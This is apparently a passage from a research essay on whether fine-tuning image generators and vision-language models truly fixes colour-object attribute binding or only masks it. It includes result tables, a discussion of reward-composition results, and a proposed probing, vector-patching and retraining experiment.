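| Model | With the picture | With a gray image | Added by the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 73.3% → 72.4% | 50.5% → 54.3% | 22.8 → 18.1 points |
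| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 79.0% → 79.0% | 51.4% → 56.2% | 27.6 → 22.8 points |
| Idefics2-8B | 73.3% → 79.0% | 52.4% → 59.7% | 20.9 → 19.3 points |

Only Idefics2 improved when shown the picture, by almost six points, and it improved slightly more when shown a gray image instead. It had probably learned which colours tend to be the right answer for which objects. Without the gray-image control, its gain would have looked like better binding. With so few questions, small changes could be due to chance, but nothing in these results suggests that training on hard negatives improved attribute binding.

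In an ablation on LLaVA-1.5, contrasting right and wrong answers had no measurable benefit over training on the right answers alone. In the BiDPO experiments on SDXL, however, preference training helped where supervised tuning had not. Whether contrast helps may depend on the model or on how the loss uses the wrong examples.

Chodavarapu measured only the models' answers, so the results do not show whether the large position gains came from a new method or from better use of an old one.

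### Changes of style that could look like changes in binding

If researchers did compare a generator's vectors before and after tuning, many of the differences might have nothing to do with binding. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, give a reason to expect this. They used models tuned on some rewards to approximate a model tuned on another. The method starts from the formula for ideal training with a KL penalty. Suppose a new reward is a weighted sum of old ones, r = Σₖ αₖrₖ. For each old reward, let pₖ be the ideal tuned model, trained with the same β. The ideal model for the new reward is then

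log p\*(x) = log p₀(x) + Σₖ αₖ [log pₖ(x) − log p₀(x)] + constant

so it can be assembled from models that already exist. For image generators, Hamidieh and colleagues approximate this by adding up the tuned denoisers' predictions with suitable weights.

Researchers tuned 13 versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, each on a different reward. Ten rewards were simple image statistics, such as saturation or sharpness, and three were learned scores, such as PickScore. The researchers then left out one version at a time and combined the other 12 to imitate it. For nine of the 13 rewards, the combination achieved more than half of the missing version's gain. The share was 86% for edge density and 74% for saturation, but only 33% for PickScore and 25% for an aesthetic score. The combinations reproduced visible effects such as stronger colours, finer texture and a centred subject on a blurred background.

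The researchers fitted the weights to the model they were imitating, so this was a reconstruction rather than a prediction. They also used only three prompts, with one seed each. Each prompt was for a single animal, so none could reveal a binding error. Still, the results suggest that different rewards can lead to partly the same style changes in a generator.

A model tuned on GenEval could have changed in similar ways, and Bhatnagar's results hinted that the tuned model's colours had become easier to recognise. A probe could then find "red" more easily in the tuned model's vectors even if the model was no better at matching the colour to the right object. Any comparison therefore needs a control model tuned on a reward unrelated to pairing attributes with objects.

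### The decisive experiment

SD3.5-Medium is a good candidate because its weights and several Flow-GRPO versions are public. Two of those versions were tuned on GenEval, one with the KL penalty and one without, and another was tuned on rendering text. The text version could serve as the control for style. But the GenEval versions have probably been trained on nearly every pair of GenEval's objects and colours, so researchers would need to tune new ones with some pairs withheld. They should repeat the training with several random seeds, since Buzeta and colleagues found that different runs can result in different methods.

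The base model also has to make enough binding errors to study. SD3.5-Medium seems to swap colours rarely with only two objects, so most prompts should have three. People would sort the pictures by type of error: swapped colours, missing objects, or colours not in the prompt. With 3,000 pictures and a swap rate of 10%, the standard error of that rate would be about half a percentage point if the pictures were independent, and somewhat larger with several pictures per prompt.

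Researchers would first train probes on the vectors of image regions, at several layers and denoising steps, to read which colour the prompt gives to the object forming in each region. They would then test the probes on object-colour pairs used in neither probe training nor fine-tuning. The most informative cases are pictures in which the base model swapped the colours. If a probe can still read the correct pairing from the vectors behind a swapped picture, the base model encoded that pairing but did not use it to colour the objects.

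A simple linear probe may not be enough to measure binding. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) reports that a single linear readout could not reliably pair attributes with objects in scenes with several objects, even when the vectors came from a pretrained vision encoder. On drawings of single faces, probes explained 92% of the variation with a pretrained network and 39% with a copy that had random weights. Probes on a generator need the same comparison, because a probe can score well above zero on an untrained network.

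To test whether a model uses the pairing of colour and object that a probe detects, researchers could run the base and tuned models on the same prompt from the same starting noise, then copy vectors from one into the other. They should copy only a few vectors at a time, such as those for the colour and object words, at one layer and in the early denoising steps. Copying every vector from the tuned model into the base model would just reproduce the tuned model's picture.

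If the base model puts the colours on the right objects when given the tuned model's word vectors, its later layers can already use a clear pairing, which favours elicitation. If the vectors help only when the later layers also have the adapter, those layers have learned something they need for binding, which favours repair. Researchers can easily test this with the adapter by setting λ to 1 in some layers and 0 in the rest. If vectors from the text-rendering model help just as much, the effect is not specific to binding.

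The same technique can locate where each model pairs colours with objects. Researchers would exchange vectors between runs on "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue cube and a red ball", and note which exchanges swap the colours in the picture. If the same components control the colours before and after tuning, the tuned model probably still uses the old method. Different components would suggest a new method, but they would not show which method is better, because models can reach equal accuracy through different circuits.

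*DifFRACT* (2026) traces how internal features of an image generator influence one another. For the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup", it found a few "red" features that weakly influenced the blue of the cup. Amplifying them turned the cup red with three of five seeds. With the other two, these features played no part in the cup's colour, and amplifying them coloured the background instead. Researchers could use this method to measure such influences before and after fine-tuning. If tuning had removed them, leakage would have become less likely at its source. If they were just as strong but something else now outweighed them, tuning would only have masked the fault.

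*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) learns one set of features for both a base model and its fine-tuned version. Some features are common to both, and others represent what fine-tuning changed. The method is designed for the small changes that narrow fine-tuning makes in language models, so researchers would have to adapt it to a denoiser.

The last step is to retrain the model briefly and check how easily the errors return. The researchers must first merge the adapter into the weights, because removing it would restore the base model exactly and prove nothing. They would then train the merged model for a short time on ordinary captioned pictures of single objects, which would neither teach it to swap colours nor train it to match colours to the right objects. People would count the swaps after, for example, 30, 300 and 3,000 steps. The base model should receive the same training, to show how many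 swaps the retraining causes by itself.

| Measurement | Repair | Elicitation | Masking (narrow gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct pairing in the vectors behind the base model's swapped pictures | Mostly missing | Readable | Missing or readable |
| Tuned word vectors copied into the base model | Help only if later layers are tuned too, or contain a pairing that the base model's lacked | Correct the colours, as does strengthening the base model's own pairing | Help mainly on trained pairs or familiar wording |
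| Binding on withheld pairs and new wording | Improves | Improves | Improves little |
| Swaps after brief retraining | Return slowly | Return quickly | Return quickly |

No single row of the table can show whether fine-tuning fixes attribute binding or only masks it. If errors return quickly, for instance, the change was shallow, but only tests with withheld pairs and new wording can then show whether fine-tuning drew out an ability the model already had or produced a narrow gain.

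A small laboratory could afford the experiment, since Zhang and Liu trained their own adapters for SD3.5-Medium on a single GPU. One short run on 14,000 pictures raised the binding score for objects left out of the training from 30% to 42%. The public version, which had trained on those objects, scored 85%. Researchers would probably need longer runs to change the inside of the model enough to study. A cheaper first version could use diffusion transformers as small as those of Wang and colleagues, where a program has the correct colour of every shape and researchers can withhold a colour-shape pair from the original training as well as from fine-tuning.
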